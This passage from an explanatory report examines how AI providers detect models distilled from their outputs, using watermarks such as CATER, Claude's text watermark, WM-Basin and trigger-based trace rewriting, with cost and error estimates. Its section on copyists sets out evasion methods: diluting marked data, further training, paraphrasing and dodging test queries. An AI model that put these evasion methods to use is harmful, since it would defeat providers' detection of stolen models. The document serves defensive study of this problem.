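These marks are also easy to remove. A copyist can convert every answer to American spelling, and *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that comparing word frequencies in marked and ordinary text reveals the synonyms. CATER therefore chooses each synonym according to the grammar of the sentence, so that each word's overall frequency hardly changes. For example, it might replace "region" with "area" after a pronoun but not after "the". With 36 grammatical labels, a rule that depends on one neighbouring word has 36 possible conditions, and one that depends on three has 46,656. A copyist would see too few examples of most conditions to tell a rule from a coincidence.

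The table compares copies trained with each kind of mark. ROUGE-L is a 100-point scale for summaries, similar to BLEU.

| Mark | p-value, translations | BLEU | p-value, summaries | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 10^−1 | 31.1 | above 10^−1 | 31.2 |
| Fixed spellings | below 10^−13 | 31.1 | below 10^−8 | 31.4 |
| Fixed synonyms | below 10^−10 | 30.8 | below 10^−8 | 31.4 |
| CATER | below 10^−7 | 30.8 | below 10^−7 | 31.2 |

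CATER's marks are harder to find but also weaker. They work only if more than half of the copyist's training data carries them.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose independent models use a marked word choice 50% of the time and a copy uses it 60% of the time. The provider wants to accuse an independent model at most 0.1% of the time and to catch a copy 90% of the time. The number of relevant occurrences it needs is approximately:

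*n* = [*z*_α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*_β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is 0.5 and *p*₁ is 0.6. The normal distribution gives *z*_α = 3.09 for the 0.1% limit and *z*_β = 1.28 for the 90% target. The numerator is 4.72 and the denominator is 0.01, so the provider needs about 470 occurrences. It accuses the suspect if the marked choice makes up more than about 57% of those occurrences.

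This cost estimate is based on 100-token questions and 400-token answers (about 300 words), with a relevant choice coming up in every second answer. If the suspect charges as much as Claude Opus 5.5, each query costs 0.84 cents.

| Marked choice in the copy | Occurrences needed | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 470 | 940 | $8 |
| 55% | 1,900 | 3,800 | $32 |
| 52% | 11,900 | 23,900 | $200 |
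| 51% | 47,800 | 95,600 | $800 |

Halving the copy's preference for the marked choice roughly quadruples the cost of the test. The cost also rises when the words involved are rare. If a relevant choice came up only once in 100 answers, the test in the first row would cost $400 and the one in the last row $40,000.

He et al. worried that providers might use CATER to sue innocent competitors, and suggested that judges require a p-value below 10^−6. Meeting that stricter standard for the 60% copy would take about 900 occurrences and cost only $15.

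The calculation depends on independent models choosing the marked word 50% of the time. If one happened to choose it 55% of the time, the test with 470 occurrences would wrongly flag that model as a copy about 18% of the time. Buying more answers raises this error rate, which would reach 90% with 1,900 occurrences.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, avoid the problem by using a secret random key to draw a new list of favoured tokens for each context, meaning the few tokens that come before. An independent model's habits then have no systematic connection with the lists. If the lists cover a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the suspect picks listed tokens a fraction *g* of the time in *n* different contexts, the p-value is at most:

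exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²)

This bound is deliberately cautious. Using it in the example would raise the number of occurrences from 470 to about 620.

### Marks in current models

Anthropic already watermarks much of the text it sells. According to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), when several words would do equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine Claude's choice, which would otherwise be random. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a text matches it. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its own tests.

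Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers API output, including from Claude models sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so copyists and honest customers both get watermarked text and Anthropic does not have to tell them apart. OpenAI mainly watermarks images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), so it may be less able to test for copies this way.

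Copies can inherit marks of this kind. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained 1,200 small models on marked mathematical reasoning for each of three versions of a watermark. The older test for such models counts favoured tokens in their answers, but it works only where the same contexts recur.

Their own method, WM-Basin, calculates how a small "probe" model's parameters would have to change to make each of the suspect's answers more likely, then averages these changes. It does the same for text the original model wrote with its real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the patterns that ordinary models share, it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 1/1,000.

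| Preceding tokens that determine each choice | Copies caught by counting tokens | Copies caught by WM-Basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

These results are for a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%. Most of the copies WM-Basin missed had failed to learn the mathematics. In a smaller test with SynthID, the type of watermark that Claude uses, WM-Basin caught 78% of copies when three preceding tokens determined each choice.

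The full test used 1,900 prompts and about 10 million tokens of answers, which would cost $200 at Opus 5.5's output price. Preparing the keys took about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and each suspect took another 1.6 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $1,350 once and about $5 per suspect. A p-value of 10^−6 would be much more expensive here than in the word-counting example, because it would require almost a million decoy keys, or about 450,000 hours of computing.

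The false-positive rate is also an average over possible keys, but a provider has to test with the key it has already put into its answers. When Chang and colleagues set the rate at 5%, a typical key flagged 4.3% of clean samples, but the worst keys flagged 23% to 26%. A provider should therefore try its own key on many unrelated models before it accuses anyone.

Xu and colleagues strengthen the mark by favouring the tokens that a copy is most likely to learn. In their most realistic test, this detected 55% of copies, compared with 24% for a simpler mark, without flagging any of 100 unmarked models. But with the mark at this strength, the original model solved only 67% of school mathematics problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker mark. They suggest marking only traffic that a provider suspects of extraction. This would spare most customers, but a heavy legitimate customer flagged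 by mistake would pay full price for worse answers, much as some researchers did under Claude Fable 5's hidden limits.

A provider can also teach the copy a secret association. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite reasoning traces to link a trigger with a target, then checked whether copies had learned the link. The check needed only a few queries, so it would cost cents, and it had essentially no false alarms. However, it works only if the copyist trains on the rewritten reasoning, and many providers now show customers at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

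*Asking Back* (2026) puts the mark in how a model interacts with users, because copyists can strip out marked word choices by paraphrasing the answers before training. In tests on 63 copies, these habits carried over better to copies built from Gemma models (88.9% relative fidelity) than to those built from Qwen models (45.2%).

None of these marks can expose a copy made from unmarked answers. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February and June ended before it announced its watermark. Dataset inference, which Chang and colleagues mention as an alternative, needs no mark. It tests whether a suspect model contains private information about the original's training data. Related tests check whether a model was trained on particular texts, but Xu and colleagues cite studies in which most of them did little better than chance on large language models. A model may fail to reproduce text it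 was trained on, or produce a passage that wasn't in its training data.

### How copyists can weaken or block the test

A copier's obvious defence is to dilute the marked data. When three preceding tokens determined each choice, WM-Basin did no better than chance if 10% or less of the training examples were marked. It caught more than 90% of copies, at a 1% false-positive rate, once the share reached 75%. A laboratory that combines Claude's answers with several other sources could easily keep the marked share below 10%.

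Further training can also hide the mark. After Chang and colleagues trained copies on 1,900 unmarked examples of code and science reasoning, WM-Basin's detection rate fell from at least 95% to 2% or less. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate much less. The mark remained in the copies' parameters, and a test that used both the parameters and the copyist's training data detected at least 82% of the copies. A provider could run that test on an open-weight copy if it had already identified the copyist's accounts and kept their traffic.

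The provider also has to guess which skill the copyist wanted. WM-Basin detected almost no sign of the mark when the copies that learned from marked mathematical reasoning answered programming or general chat questions. Copied coding skills are especially hard to detect because, as Anthropic acknowledges, code leaves fewer free choices and so carries less of the watermark. MiniMax and the operators linked to Alibaba both wanted coding skills.

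Copyists may also be able to get unmarked answers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably mark text when a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

The suspect's operator can refuse to sell to the provider or close its account, but first it has to notice the test. The 940 ordinary questions in the example are fewer than the average account sent in the Alibaba-linked campaign, so the operator would find the provider as hard to recognise as the provider found the copyists. The operator could also paraphrase every answer before returning it, which would take more computing and might lower quality. If a company keeps its copy for internal use, the provider has no API to test.

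### Innocent reasons for a match

A suspect can carry the watermark without having copied anything through the API. People publish text that Claude wrote, and the watermark remains when someone copies that text, so a company that trains on public web pages may train on a good deal of marked text. Xu and colleagues say their test detects training on any marked text, so it cannot show how the company obtained that text.

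The provider's outputs in public text would probably affect a model less than deliberate distillation, because they would make up a smaller share of its training data. But a large enough test can detect even a 51% preference, so a provider that keeps buying answers until the result is significant will increasingly accuse companies that trained only on public text. It would do better to decide beforehand how strong a preference counts as evidence of copying, and to compare the suspect with other models trained on recent web pages.

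The suspect might also have trained on another company's copy, or on a data set that someone else collected from Claude. If an API secretly forwards its customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic says happened with requests to Moonshot's Kimi models, the answers will carry Claude's mark even if nobody has trained a copy. Forwarding may also break Anthropic's rules, but it is a different offence from training a copy.

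### Using a positive result

By the time a test comes back positive, the copyist has already collected the answers and trained a model. The result also doesn't identify the accounts used, because Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Investigators can start from the subject in which the suspect shows the watermark. If it appears only in answers about mathematics, for example, they can search old traffic for accounts that collected mathematical reasoning.

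A separate key for each account would work poorly against a campaign spread evenly over 25,000 accounts, because each key would mark only 0.004% of the collected answers. Sharing one extra key among all accounts already under suspicion would be more practical. If a copy carried that key's mark, the provider would have evidence that at least some of its suspicions were right.

The low cost also lets a provider test many APIs routinely. Suppose it tests 500 at $200 each, for a total of $100,000 plus computing, and five of them are copies. With WM-Basin's best overall results, it would catch about four copies and wrongly accuse 0.5 APIs on average. About 89% of its accusations would be correct, since the base rate here is 1%, ten times the rate assumed earlier for customer accounts. The four copies would still need further investigation, because the mark could have come from public text or a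 third party's data.
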